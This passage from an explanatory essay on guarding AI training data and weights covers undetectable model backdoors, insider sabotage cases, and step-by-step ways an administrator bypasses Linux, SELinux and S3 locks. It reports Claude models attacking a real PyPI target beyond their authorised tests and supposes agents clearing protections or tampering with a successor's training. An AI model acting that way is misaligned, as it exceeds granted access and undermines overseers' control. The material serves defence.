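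The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see. In the black-box case, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can backdoor any classifier in this case by building a digital signature check into it. If the input contains a valid signature, hidden in small changes to its numbers, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Finding an input on which the two versions differ would amount to forging a signature. However, a tester who could read the weights might notice the added signature check.

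In the white-box case, the tester sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers that training started from. The team proved that undetectable backdoors are still possible in two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer runs the normal algorithm on the correct data and cheats only when choosing the random numbers. These numbers contain a pattern that the key holder can exploit, but they look random to everyone else.

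These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as nearly all cryptography does. Spotting the pattern in random Fourier features would be at least as hard as solving some long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, it would mean finding a faint pattern in noisy data, which is related to finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

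Researchers have published quantum algorithms for certain problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. These algorithms don't seem to undermine the theorem. The proof for random Fourier features relies on general lattices, and a method that exploits the extra structure doesn't automatically work on them. The neural network proof doesn't use lattices, and the black-box construction can use any secure signature scheme.

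The bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only classifiers, and its white-box part only very simple ones. It doesn't prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, and researchers do find some planted behaviours in practice. It does rule out a general-purpose inspection that could certify any model as clean.

Hash checks avoid this problem because the company has a record of the exact file that honest training produced, which the theorem's tester lacks. A backdoored model may look just like a clean model that training could have produced, but in practice its hash won't match that of the recorded file.

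This only helps if the original was clean. In the bank's case, the firm that trained the model was the attacker, so there was never a clean file to record. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could instead require proof that the training ran correctly, with random numbers that the trainer did not choose. They also considered training the delivered model a little further to remove the backdoor, but showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive this.

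### Access and permission

To guard the files, a company has to decide which changes it allows. The operating system lets any account with write access change a file. By that rule, no change an administrator made would count as tampering, but the strict definition of integrity also requires permission for the particular change.

A dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, shows the difference. In November 2024, ByteDance told its staff that an intern had written and altered code to attack his team's training runs that June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. According to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the company sued the intern, Keyu Tian, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus costs and a public apology.

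ByteDance won only a small part of what it sought. The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages as an intern, but rejected the claims for damages and an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

Tian and his former colleagues still disagree about what happened. Tian admits using scripts to stop or stall another intern's programs about five times over ten days, and says he did it because the other intern was mistreating colleagues. The former colleagues allege nearly five months of sabotage across several projects, including noise added to a shared copy of some weights. According to 虎嗅网, they say that the trouble with those weights ended only when someone downloaded a fresh copy, and that nobody suspected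 sabotage at the time. If this is accurate, noise can be harder to spot than Banerjee and Aarne suggest, at least when nobody compares the file with the original, for example with a hash check, which would have revealed the change immediately.

Even by Tian's own account, he interfered with other people's work without permission. An intern on a shared project needs a login to the shared machines, so a working login doesn't make a change authorised. Tian says he meant well, but a good motive isn't permission either. If the administrator in the running example deletes text from a shard because it seems offensive, the shard has still lost its integrity.

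Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model ended in a much harsher penalty. An algorithm engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and had to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), which cites an announcement by China's top prosecutors. The headline describes the act as deleting data, which is easier to notice and prove than a subtle alteration.

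### A change to the instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the written instructions it receives with each user's message. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised because it broke company policy and bypassed the required review.

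The company didn't name the person, but it promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an insider was responsible. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

This case is easier to judge than the one at ByteDance because xAI already had a procedure for approving changes, so deciding whether this one was authorised only required checking whether it had followed that procedure. The case also shows a gap in any protection that covers only data and weights. Grok's weights did not need to change, so a hash check on them would have passed while the bot was posting about South Africa. A company that wants to protect a model's behaviour also has to guard its prompt.

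### When an executive gives the order

Approval procedures are less useful when the person in charge of them is the attacker. Suppose the company's chief executive tells an engineer to train the model to favour the executive's interests, and to keep quiet about it. Banerjee and Aarne call this hidden behaviour a secret loyalty. They warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. The engineer has write access and the chief executive's instruction, and every signature on the new weights could be valid.

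If the chief executive may approve any change, this one is authorised. Banerjee and Aarne avoid that conclusion by defining AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change violates integrity even if someone senior approved it. But secrecy alone can't be the test, because companies keep most of their ordinary training work from the public and competitors.

A better test is whom the executive is hiding the change from. A chief executive has authority over the model on the company's behalf, but an order that has to be kept from the board, or from the staff who review changes, probably goes beyond that authority. Volkswagen, one of Banerjee and Aarne's historical examples, sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected an official test. The engineers who wrote the software were doing what people above them wanted, but few people would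 say the company had properly authorised it.

The company needs to write down in advance who can approve a change to the weights, and make the rule apply to its executives. Requiring a second approver helps, if that person can refuse without losing their job. Keeping a change log that executives cannot edit also helps. Neither measure would stop a group of senior people acting together.

### AI agents with write access

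The company might also let an AI agent maintain its dataset through an account that can write to the shards. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned that a misaligned agent could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. An agent could also make unauthorised changes without any such plan, by pursuing its assigned task too single-mindedly.

Something like this happened during security tests of Anthropic's Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems. Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models were also running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

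While pursuing a fictional target, Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* entry lists a real security company among the victims. Anthropic attributed the attack to biased reasoning and recklessness, according to *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026).

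The upload was closer to poisoning than to tampering, because PyPI lets anyone publish a package and the model did not need to alter an existing one. The testers had authorised attacks on imaginary targets, and the model carried one out on the real internet. How much blame it deserves may depend on what it had been told about its surroundings, but the attack was unauthorised either way.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to try some edits on a test copy of a dataset, but the agent receives the live folder by mistake. It edits a shard, and the log shows a permitted account doing the kind of work the engineer asked for. The change is still unauthorised, because nobody gave permission to alter the live data.

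Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is laborious. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, then found the fourth in transcripts it had missed. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An easier precaution is to give the agent write access only to a copy, and have someone else decide whether the result should replace the original.

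### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. It was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025). Internal parties include administrators and other employees.

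However, the Act has a developer describe its own security practices and then follow them, rather than setting a standard. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if the developer fails to follow them. The Act doesn't define "unauthorised", so it doesn't settle the case of the chief executive.

The framework requirement is also narrow, applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight for each token of data. The running example would therefore take 6 × 70 billion × 2.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a hundredth of the threshold.

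Developers above the computing threshold must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include unauthorised modification of the weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out. A developer that caught an administrator swapping a model before anyone was hurt would not have to report the swap under that heading.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess people's credit, to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against data poisoning and against model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

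This wording covers insiders less clearly than California's does. An administrator is arguably not a third party, although the sentence on poisoning doesn't say who the attacker has to be. It is also unclear whether a finished model that someone swaps after training counts as a component used in training. Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company should check which date applies to it.

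Since August 2025, Article 55 has required adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the running example falls below this threshold too, with about a tenth as many operations. But if another firm built a hiring tool on the company's model, Article 15 could apply to the tool.

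Criminal law may matter more to the administrator personally. Banerjee and Aarne think American prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against an insider with no foreign backing, but say the Act is untested against employees who subvert a model through legitimate access. Part of the difficulty is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

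The same Act also prohibits intentionally causing damage without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an administrator who had deleted his employer's files and disabled its backups before resigning. He argued that deleting files was part of his job. The court replied that his job did not permit him to damage the company's systems. An administrator who is allowed to move and restore shards, but has rewritten one, would have much the same difficulty arguing that the change was authorised.

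## Read-only marks on a computer, and why its administrator can remove them

The obvious way to protect the finished shards is to mark them read-only, so that the computer refuses to write to them. Linux, the operating system on most AI training clusters, has several such marks, and related systems have others. Nearly all of them will stop a researcher with an ordinary login. The administrator in the running example can usually get past them with a command or two, for reasons that fit in a short argument:

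1. A mark is only a setting, and some software has to enforce it.
2. Anyone who can change that software or its settings, or reach the data beneath it, can get around the mark.
3. On an ordinary computer, root can do all of this.
4. So a mark on an ordinary computer does not bind root.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for files on a normal disk, which stores whatever the operating system sends it. Premise 2 is true almost by definition, although getting around a mark isn't the same as getting away with it. That leaves premise 3, and the stronger protections all try to make it false by taking some power away from root. Someone else then has to hold that power, or nobody can until the machine restarts. (Cloud retention locks move the enforcing software to computers that the administrator can't log in to.)

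### Permission bits

Each file on a Linux system has an owner and a set of permission bits that control whether the owner, a named group and everyone else can read, write or run it. The kernel checks these bits when a program opens the file. If the company removes write permission from a shard, a researcher who tries to edit it gets an error.

The file's owner can restore write permission at any time. The administrator doesn't need to, because root bypasses the permission check and can edit the shard without it. The edit updates the shard's modification time, but root can reset that too.

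In Linux, this exemption is named CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE. It is one of about 40 capabilities, the separate units of root's power. The others, listed in the Linux man-pages, are a fairly good guide to how root gets past the other marks.

### The immutable flag

The command `chattr +i` sets a stronger mark, the immutable flag. Nobody can open a flagged file for writing, delete it or rename it, and Ubuntu manpages note that the restriction applies "even to the superuser" (root).

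The immutable attribute prevents even the administrator from changing a file until it is cleared. Any process with the capability CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE can clear it, and root normally has that capability. An administrator can therefore run `chattr -i`, edit a shard and run `chattr +i`, after which the shard looks as well protected as before.

An administrator can sometimes change a file without clearing the flag. The Linux manual page *chattr(1)* warns that the flag doesn't affect programs that already have the file open for writing. If the administrator uses a program to open a shard for writing the day before the company locks it, and leaves the program running, that program can still change the shard afterwards. Some file systems also don't support every flag, so a company with shards on a shared cluster should check that the flag works there.

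The company could try to make premise 3 false by withholding CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE from the administrator. A Linux process that gives up a capability can regain it only by running a program specially marked to grant it, and a setting called the bounding set limits what such programs can grant. The administrator's login could therefore start without the right to clear the flag.

But root would still have other ways around the flag. CAP_SYS_MODULE allows loading new code into the kernel, including code that ignores the flag. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many unrelated tasks that, according to the Linux man-pages, it could be called "the new root". The company would have to withhold these capabilities too, but an administrator can't do much of the job without them, and whoever sets up the logins still has them all.

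### Writing to the disk beneath the files

Root can also leave the marks in place and change the data underneath. A disk stores data in numbered blocks, and software called a file system keeps track of which blocks belong to which file. Linux also lets root read and write the whole disk as a single device, so the administrator can look up the blocks that hold the shard and write new text into them. This never opens the shard as a file, so the kernel never checks its permission bits or immutable flag.

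Writing directly to the disk is riskier than editing the file, because it can corrupt the file system or crash the machine if the disk is in use. Linux 6.8, released in March 2024, addressed this problem with a build option called *Allow writing to mounted block devices*. If a company switches the option off, the kernel stops programs from writing directly to a disk while its file system is in use.

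In a February 2024 exchange with fellow kernel developer Theodore Ts'o (2024), Jan Kara, who wrote the option, said that the default was still to allow such writes because some existing disk tools needed fixing first. The protection is also narrow. Kara describes it as protecting a device's page cache, the kernel's copy of disk data in memory. The administrator may still be able to send commands straight to the disk hardware, and could also disconnect the file system, edit the blocks while the disk is idle and reconnect it.

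### Read-only mounts and container volumes

Mounting a file system connects it to a computer's folders. If the company mounts the dataset read-only, a single setting covers all 10,000 shards, and programs that try to write to any of them get an error. But CAP_SYS_ADMIN includes the right to mount file systems, so the administrator can remount the dataset as writable, make the edit and then make it read-only again.

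If the shards are on a separate storage server that shares them read-only over the network, root on the training machine can't change the server's settings or write to its disks. Premise 3 is false for the training machine's administrator but still true for the server's. In a small company, one person may administer both machines.

Companies often run models inside containers, isolated environments that share one machine's kernel. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, can attach a packaged set of files to a container as an "image volume". It mounts these volumes read-only and prevents programs from running the files in them (Kubernetes, 2024). One use case in the design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-4639*, is attaching a language model's weights next to the program that serves the model. The feature is stable and on by default in version 1.36, according to Kubernetes' *Use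 an Image Volume With a Pod*.

This helps protect the company's weights if an attacker exploits a flaw in the serving program and takes control of it. The program can read the weights but can't write to them, and even root inside a container usually lacks the right to remount a volume.

A read-only mount does little against an administrator of the host machine, who has root outside the container and can reach the disk where the files are stored. Someone can also change the weights without writing to the volume, because Kubernetes can identify a package by a movable name such as `latest`. If they can publish a new package with altered weights under that name, they can wait for the container to restart and fetch it. Kubernetes will then mount the altered weights read-only.

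### BSD security levels

The BSD systems, a family of operating systems descended from Unix, have an older way to restrict root. The kernel keeps a number called the security level. Root can raise it at any time, but only init, the first program to run at startup, can lower it.

According to OpenBSD's *securelevel* manual page, level 1 stops root from removing system immutable flags, opening the kernel's memory or writing directly to a disk with a mounted file system. Level 2 blocks direct writes to every disk, mounted or not, so root can't unmount a disk and then write to it, as it could at level 1.

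If the company kept its shards on an OpenBSD server at level 2 and gave them the immutable flag, the administrator's commands to clear the flag and to write to the disk would both fail. NetBSD, a related system, also blocks new mounts at level 2 and lets existing ones change only from writable to read-only. Premise 3 is then false, at least while the system is running.

The administrator can still reboot. The level starts low and the start-up programs run before it rises, so someone who can edit one of those programs can add a line that alters the shard on the next boot. NetBSD's *secmodel_securelevel(9)* therefore recommends protecting the kernel and every program, script and configuration file used at that stage. All of them belong to the trusted base. FreeBSD's help text has a similar warning, and FreeBSD leaves the security levels off by default. Even a carefully protected system usually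 has a single-user repair mode in which the level stays low, so the company also has to control access to the machine's console.

isopenbsdsecu.re's *Secure levels*, part of a critical website about OpenBSD's defences, dismisses the whole mechanism. It argues that a single exploitable flaw in the kernel would undo the restrictions, and it quotes the project's founder, Theo de Raadt, who answered a report of a simple bypass in 2005 with "Securelevels are useless."

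Two of the site's criticisms matter less for the shards. One is that security levels don't stop an intruder from reading data, but the company only needs to stop the administrator from changing it. The other is that someone has to raise the level by hand, but OpenBSD normally sets it at boot. The criticism about kernel flaws is more serious, and it applies equally to the Linux marks, because the kernel enforces those too.

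### Mandatory access control

Permission bits let a file's owner decide who can use it. Mandatory access control instead applies a system-wide policy that owners can't override. The best-known version for Linux is SELinux, which began as a project of the US National Security Agency.

Red Hat's *Using SELinux* explains that SELinux gives every process and file a label, and the kernel blocks any access that no rule allows. For example, if the rules let a web server read web pages but not the database's files, an attacker who takes over the web server can't use it to open those files.

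The company could label its shards as training data and write an SELinux policy that allows the training program to read them but blocks all writes. Even a process running as root couldn't write to them, because SELinux checks the process's label rather than the account's name. The policy could also block direct access to the disk.

A standard installation is much less strict. Red Hat's version of Linux labels all users, including administrators, "unconfined" by default, and SELinux places only minimal restrictions on them. Root can type `setenforce 0` to put SELinux into permissive mode, in which it logs forbidden actions but allows them. Root can also set an option that turns SELinux off completely at the next boot. The administrator can remove the protection, so premise 3 remains true.

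To change this, the company has to assign the administrator a confined role. SELinux has separate roles for managing databases, logs, web servers and SELinux itself. The general system administrator's role includes all of these powers unless the company separates out the security ones. SELinux also has a switch that blocks changes to its policy and mode until the next reboot. Some users found that the switch didn't work on their machines, so the company should test it.

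### A public machine with the root password given away

In June 2002, the developer Russell Coker tested whether SELinux could confine root by letting visitors to LinuxTag, a conference in Karlsruhe, log in as root on a computer there. Later that month, Coker put a similar machine on the internet. Coker described what happened in Linux Journal's *Root for All on the SE Linux Play Machine*.

Nearly everyone at the conference tried `rm -rf /`, which tells the computer to delete all its files. The system survived because the policy didn't allow this root account to write to or delete system files. But a colleague of Coker's, who had been using the machine for real work under the same role as the visitors, lost all his files. Later, someone who wanted to install a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's access) found that none of the necessary folders were writable. Many visitors refused to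 believe they were root, and some compiled their own tools to check.

Visitors found mistakes in the policy. On the internet machine, they could read but not change the file of scrambled passwords. They could also write to a small memory chip that held start-up settings, which might have let them weaken the system at the next boot. At a conference in 2003, one person used a task-scheduling program to access a file in another account. Coker fixed each problem, but at a company, the first person to find such a mistake could be the administrator the policy is meant to restrict.

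When Coker announced the internet machine on a Debian mailing list, a reader called Derek asked, "If you can't do any damage as root, are you still really root?" The visitors had an account named root, but Coker had kept the power to manage the machine. Coker's instructions for setting up a similar machine include giving another account administrative rights first, because root won't have them.

So SELinux can make premise 3 false for one administrator, but not for everyone. The company could let the administrator manage disks and user accounts while a security officer controls the policy. The administrator then can't change a shard alone, though the officer might be able to.

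### SELinux with a deployed AI model

More recently, ADMIN's *Securing AI model deployments with SELinux* (2025) reported experiments on protecting a model that was already in use. The team installed ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on a Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 computer and made it available to other programs over a network interface. They then tried four kinds of attack:

- changing the model file without permission
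- running unauthorised workloads
- stealing files
- tampering with directories.

They tried these with SELinux in permissive mode, where only ordinary permissions could stop an attack, and again with SELinux enforcing its policy. The policy used restricted user roles and a file label normally used for content that several services can read but not change. The magazine reports that enforcement blocked unauthorised access, modification and misuse of the computer's resources.

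This supports using SELinux against an intruder or an employee with a restricted login, but it isn't much evidence about administrators. None of the four scenarios includes someone with root who switches off enforcement, loads a new policy or writes directly to the underlying disk. The comparison depended on putting SELinux into permissive mode, which the administrator in the running example could also do on a standard installation.

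The model was also small. ResNet-18's roughly 12 million weights fit in one file of less than 50 MB, while the company has thousands of much larger files. The same rules could apply to all of them, but every machine with access to the storage would need the right policy. The administrator could change the files from a forgotten server with SELinux turned off.

### Kernel lockdown and verified boot

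SELinux runs inside the kernel, so an administrator who can alter the kernel can disable it. Matthew Garrett, who spent seven years getting a defence against this into Linux, explains on the blog mjg59 that root is a privileged user, separate from the kernel. But in practice the boundary between them used to be weak, because root could load new kernel code or write directly to the kernel's memory.

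Many computers have Secure Boot, which checks digital signatures on the software that starts the machine, including the kernel. This gives little protection if root can alter the running kernel afterwards. Root could install a program that repeats the alteration after every boot, while the signed kernel on the disk stays unchanged.

Kernel lockdown, which Linux has included since version 5.4, is meant to close this gap. According to the Linux manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it blocks access to the kernel's memory, generally requires valid signatures on any code loaded into the kernel, and restricts ways of using hardware to change the kernel indirectly. Its integrity mode stops root from changing the kernel, and its stricter confidentiality mode also stops root from reading secrets in the kernel's memory. Garrett recommends integrity mode for general use because confidentiality mode blocks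 many legitimate debugging tools. Either mode lasts until the machine reboots.

Whether lockdown is on depends on the version of Linux. According to the manual, it starts automatically with Secure Boot on common types of machine, but JM01085758 notes in *Kernel Lockdown*, a user's page on the Gentoo wiki, that the Gentoo version of Linux leaves it off by default.

Under lockdown, root can no longer change the enforcing software, so that part of premise 3 is false. But lockdown doesn't cover ordinary files, so the administrator can still clear an immutable flag, remount a disk or write to its blocks. The table compares what the administrator could do to a shard as root, ignoring reboots and kernel flaws.

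| Protection | Edit the shard directly | Remove the protection, then edit | Write to the disk beneath | Alter the running kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission bits | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Immutable flag | Refused | Works | Works | Works |
| Read-only mount | Refused | Works | Works | Works |
| Immutable flag and BSD level 2 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| SELinux, administrator unconfined | Works | Works | Works | Works |
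| SELinux, administrator confined | Refused | Refused | Refused if the policy covers it | Refused if the policy covers it |
| Lockdown alone | Works | Not needed | Works | Refused |

On Linux, the best local protection therefore combines Secure Boot, which checks the kernel; lockdown, which stops root from altering it; and SELinux, which keeps a confined administrator away from the shards, the disk and the policy.

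Even this combination has a weak point at start-up, because in common Linux set-ups Secure Boot checks the kernel but not the options passed to it, and one of those options turns SELinux off. The company also has to protect the start-up configuration, for example by signing the options together with the kernel. Coker had a related problem at LinuxTag, and restricted access to the folder with the start-up files after a visitor reported a possible way to work out a password from those files.

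The company still has to trust the people who hold the signing keys, whoever controls the SELinux policy, and the kernel itself. The kernel is very large, and bugs can remain in it for years. Red Hat mentions an Anthropic scan that found a 23-year-old vulnerability. One serious flaw might be enough to let an attacker bypass these protections, though not every flaw would.

Finally, someone with physical access can remove the disk and connect it to another computer, whose kernel will not enforce the first computer's rules. Hash-based protections such as fs-verity and dm-verity can help reveal changes made this way.

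### What weak marks are still good for

A mark that the administrator can remove may still be worth setting, since most damaging changes probably don't come from a determined administrator. A filtering job may write to last month's folder by mistake, or a clean-up script may delete the wrong folder. Permission bits will stop such a script if it runs under an ordinary account, but not if it runs as root. The immutable flag stops it in both cases, because a script written without the flag in mind has no command to clear it. An AI agent with root access is less predictable, and may clear the flag if it gets an error while trying to finish a task.

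Read-only marks also limit malicious software that has taken over one program but doesn't have root access. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System to Combat Ransomware's Capability to Encrypt* describes a more active version of this defence.

In this 2026 paper, two detectors watch for signs that a process is about to encrypt people's files, as ransomware does before demanding payment. When either detector raises an alarm, a background program changes a setting in SELinux. The suspected process can still read files, but the kernel blocks it from writing to users' files other than temporary ones. The same approach could protect the company's shards from ransomware, although an administrator who controls SELinux could change the setting back.

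A weak read-only mark is useful against the administrator mainly because removing it can leave a record. An edit to a writable shard may look like any other disk activity, and the administrator can say it was a mistake. To edit a shard that has the immutable flag, the administrator has to clear the flag, make the edit and set the flag again, which is hard to explain as an accident if the company has a record of the commands.

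Linux may not keep such a record by default, so the company has to set up auditing for changes to the flags. It should also record direct writes to the disk, which would otherwise bypass the log. SELinux logs the actions it refuses, but not those the permission bits have already blocked, so its log can miss a researcher's failed attempt to edit a shard. Lockdown produces a kernel message naming the process that tried something forbidden.

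An administrator with root access can normally turn off auditing and edit the logs stored on the same computer, so the company should send each entry immediately to another machine that the administrator doesn't control. The administrator can still stop the logging, but the entries already sent will remain, and a sudden gap is a reason to investigate.

The records are most useful if people rarely have a good reason to clear the marks. If engineers unlock shards every day to fix formatting errors, nobody will notice one more unlocking. Putting each correction in a new version of the dataset avoids this, because nobody should then need to unlock a finished shard, and even a single `chattr -i` in the log is worth investigating.

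## Write-once storage that refuses the administrator

Write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many"), prevents stored data from being changed or deleted, either for a set time or permanently. Unlike an immutable flag, it can restrict the administrator, provided that a separate system, run by someone else, enforces the restriction.

Vendors use the related term "immutable storage" loosely. TechTarget's *Immutable storage* lists both the Linux `chattr` command and write-once tape, though root can undo `chattr` protection with one command and can't undo the tape's. A company choosing a product therefore needs to ask who can switch the protection off.

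### From burned disks to software locks

American stockbrokers must keep records of their trades and business messages, often for three years, and a dishonest firm may want to get rid of those records. Their regulator therefore faced much the same problem as the company, because the people who run the storage may be the ones who want to change what is in it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1997) amended its Rule 17a-4 to let brokers keep these records electronically, provided the format was "non-rewriteable, non-erasable". The usual example was an optical disk, on which a laser burned a pattern into a metal film. No command can reverse the burn, so root can't edit the disk any more than another user can.

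Someone could still burn a second disk with altered records and throw the first away. Such a swap is harder to hide because the SEC also required brokers to give each disk a serial number, date the records, keep a duplicate, and ensure that an outside party could retrieve the data.

According to Network Computing's *Long-Term Storage & Compliance*, magneto-optical write-once disks were the only reliable option until 2002, when the storage company EMC released its Centera system. Brokers and vendors then asked whether they could use ordinary rewriteable hard disks if the storage system prevented rewriting.

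The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed electronic storage systems as long as their built-in control codes prevented anyone from altering a record until its retention period ended. Nobody could turn off the codes in the systems it described. The SEC rejected systems that relied on passwords or approval policies, because these only make a change less likely. It also rejected systems that relied on a fingerprint of each record, because a fingerprint can reveal a change but can't restore the original.

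Cloud retention locks work on the same principle. The disks in a provider's data centre are as rewriteable as the company's own, and software blocks changes to the data, as with the immutable flag. But the company's administrator can't log in to the computers that run that software.

In October 2022, the SEC relaxed its rule to let brokers use a complete audit trail instead of write-once storage, according to its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). The trail has to record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and the firm must be able to recreate the original. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, its chair compared the old rule to burning a music CD and said the new option could save firms from keeping a separate write-once copy. An audit trail is a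 reasonable substitute for a broker with good records, but it wouldn't help the company much if the administrator could edit both the trail and the saved originals.

### What S3 Object Lock refuses

Amazon's S3 service stores files as objects in containers called buckets. In a bucket with versioning turned on, uploading a file under an existing name creates a new version and keeps the old one, and each version has its own ID. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that a lock applies to a single version. The user sets a date before which S3 will not delete or overwrite that version, and chooses one of two modes.

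**Governance mode** stops most users from deleting a locked version early or changing its lock. Anyone with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can still do both if the request explicitly asks for a bypass. AWS's web console includes that request by default, so an administrator with the permission could delete a locked shard there without explicitly asking. Governance mode is useful for preventing accidents and testing settings, but it restricts the administrator only if someone else controls the permission.

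In **compliance mode**, no user, including the root user of the AWS account, can delete the version, shorten the retention period or change the mode until the retention date passes. Users with the right permission can extend the period. If the company locked its 10,000 shards this way for two years, an administrator with root access to every training machine and the root login to the AWS account would still get an "Access Denied" error when trying to delete a locked version.

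S3 also has legal holds, which have no end date and so suit a company that doesn't know how long an investigation or audit will last. But any user with permission to place a hold can also remove one, so a legal hold alone may not restrict the administrator.

A newer option, variable retention, is for data the company needs to keep until some future event. The company turns on an "event hold" and sets a duration, such as one year. The version stays locked while the hold is on, and when someone releases the hold, S3 sets the end date to one year later. The company could use this to keep training data while a model is in service and for a year afterwards. An administrator who released the hold early would still have to wait a year to delete the data. Reducing the duration first wouldn't help, because S3 doesn't move the end date earlier than its current value.

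A mistake in the set-up can leave one shard unprotected. A bucket can have a default lock for all uploads, but settings on an individual upload override it. Someone who controls the upload could give one shard a one-day lock in governance mode while the other 9,999 get two years in compliance mode. The company can set a minimum lock period in the bucket's access policy, and it should also check the lock mode and end date of every shard after the upload.

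### Why a file name is not enough

Locking a version of a file in S3 doesn't prevent someone from uploading a new version under the same name. The administrator can download a shard, add 250 poisoned documents, and upload the result as a new version. When the training program requests the shard by name, S3 returns the newest version, so the model trains on the altered text even though the original is still locked and intact.

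Deletion can mislead people in a similar way. AWS's *Why can I delete objects even after I turned on Object Lock* distinguishes two kinds of delete request. A permanent delete specifies a version ID, and S3 refuses it if that version is in compliance mode. A simple delete gives only the file name, and S3 always accepts it, adding a marker that makes the file look deleted while keeping the data. A training program that skips missing files would then train without the shard.

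To avoid both problems, the training job has to request exact versions of the shards. When the filter finishes writing the shards, the company can save a list of their names and version IDs, known as a manifest, and lock that too. An altered shard will have a new ID that isn't on the list. A delete marker doesn't matter, because the job can still fetch the old version by its ID.

The company can also enforce this with S3's permissions. Reading the newest version of a file and reading a specified version require different permissions. If the training job has only the second permission, a request that leaves out the version ID will fail, so a programmer who forgets the ID will find out immediately.

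The job's launch settings still have to specify which manifest to use, usually in one line. An administrator who can edit that line can point the job to a different manifest or bucket. The company now has to guard one line instead of 10 TB, but someone other than the administrator has to control it. The company also has to trust S3 to return the right data for each ID, unless it pins every shard by its hash.

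The servers should likewise load the weights by version ID, for the same reason that a movable Kubernetes name such as `latest` is risky.

### Other ways around a lock

According to AWS, the only way to delete a compliance-mode object early is to delete the account that holds it. Anyone with the account's root login could destroy the entire dataset this way. The attack would be very conspicuous and couldn't plant altered text. AWS normally keeps the contents of a closed account for 90 days, during which the owner can reopen it. The company should still keep the root login away from the administrator and store a second copy of the dataset in an account with a different owner.

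Locks also expire, after which the administrator can permanently delete the original shard and upload an altered one. The replacement gets a new version ID, so a job that specifies the old ID will stop with an error instead of training on the altered text. But the company will have lost the shard if it has no other copy, so the lock should last at least until training is over and the company no longer expects to investigate the data.

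A lock with an expiry date depends on the storage system's clock. If the company runs its own storage server, an administrator may be able to end the lock early by setting the clock past that date. Customers can't set the clock in S3.

The provider's staff are harder to rule out. AWS's software stops customers from altering locked data, but AWS employees maintain that software, and customers can't inspect what they do. Li, Ma and Li warn in *WORM-SEAL* that write-once storage enforced by software offers limited protection where insider attacks are likely. The consulting firm Cohasset Associates has assessed Object Lock for use under the SEC's rule. This is some evidence that the design works as described, but it can't show that every engineer is honest. I think the lock is still a large improvement in the running example, because the administrator could have altered a shard alone and now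 needs an accomplice at AWS with unusual access. The lock might not be much of an obstacle to a government that can compel AWS to cooperate.

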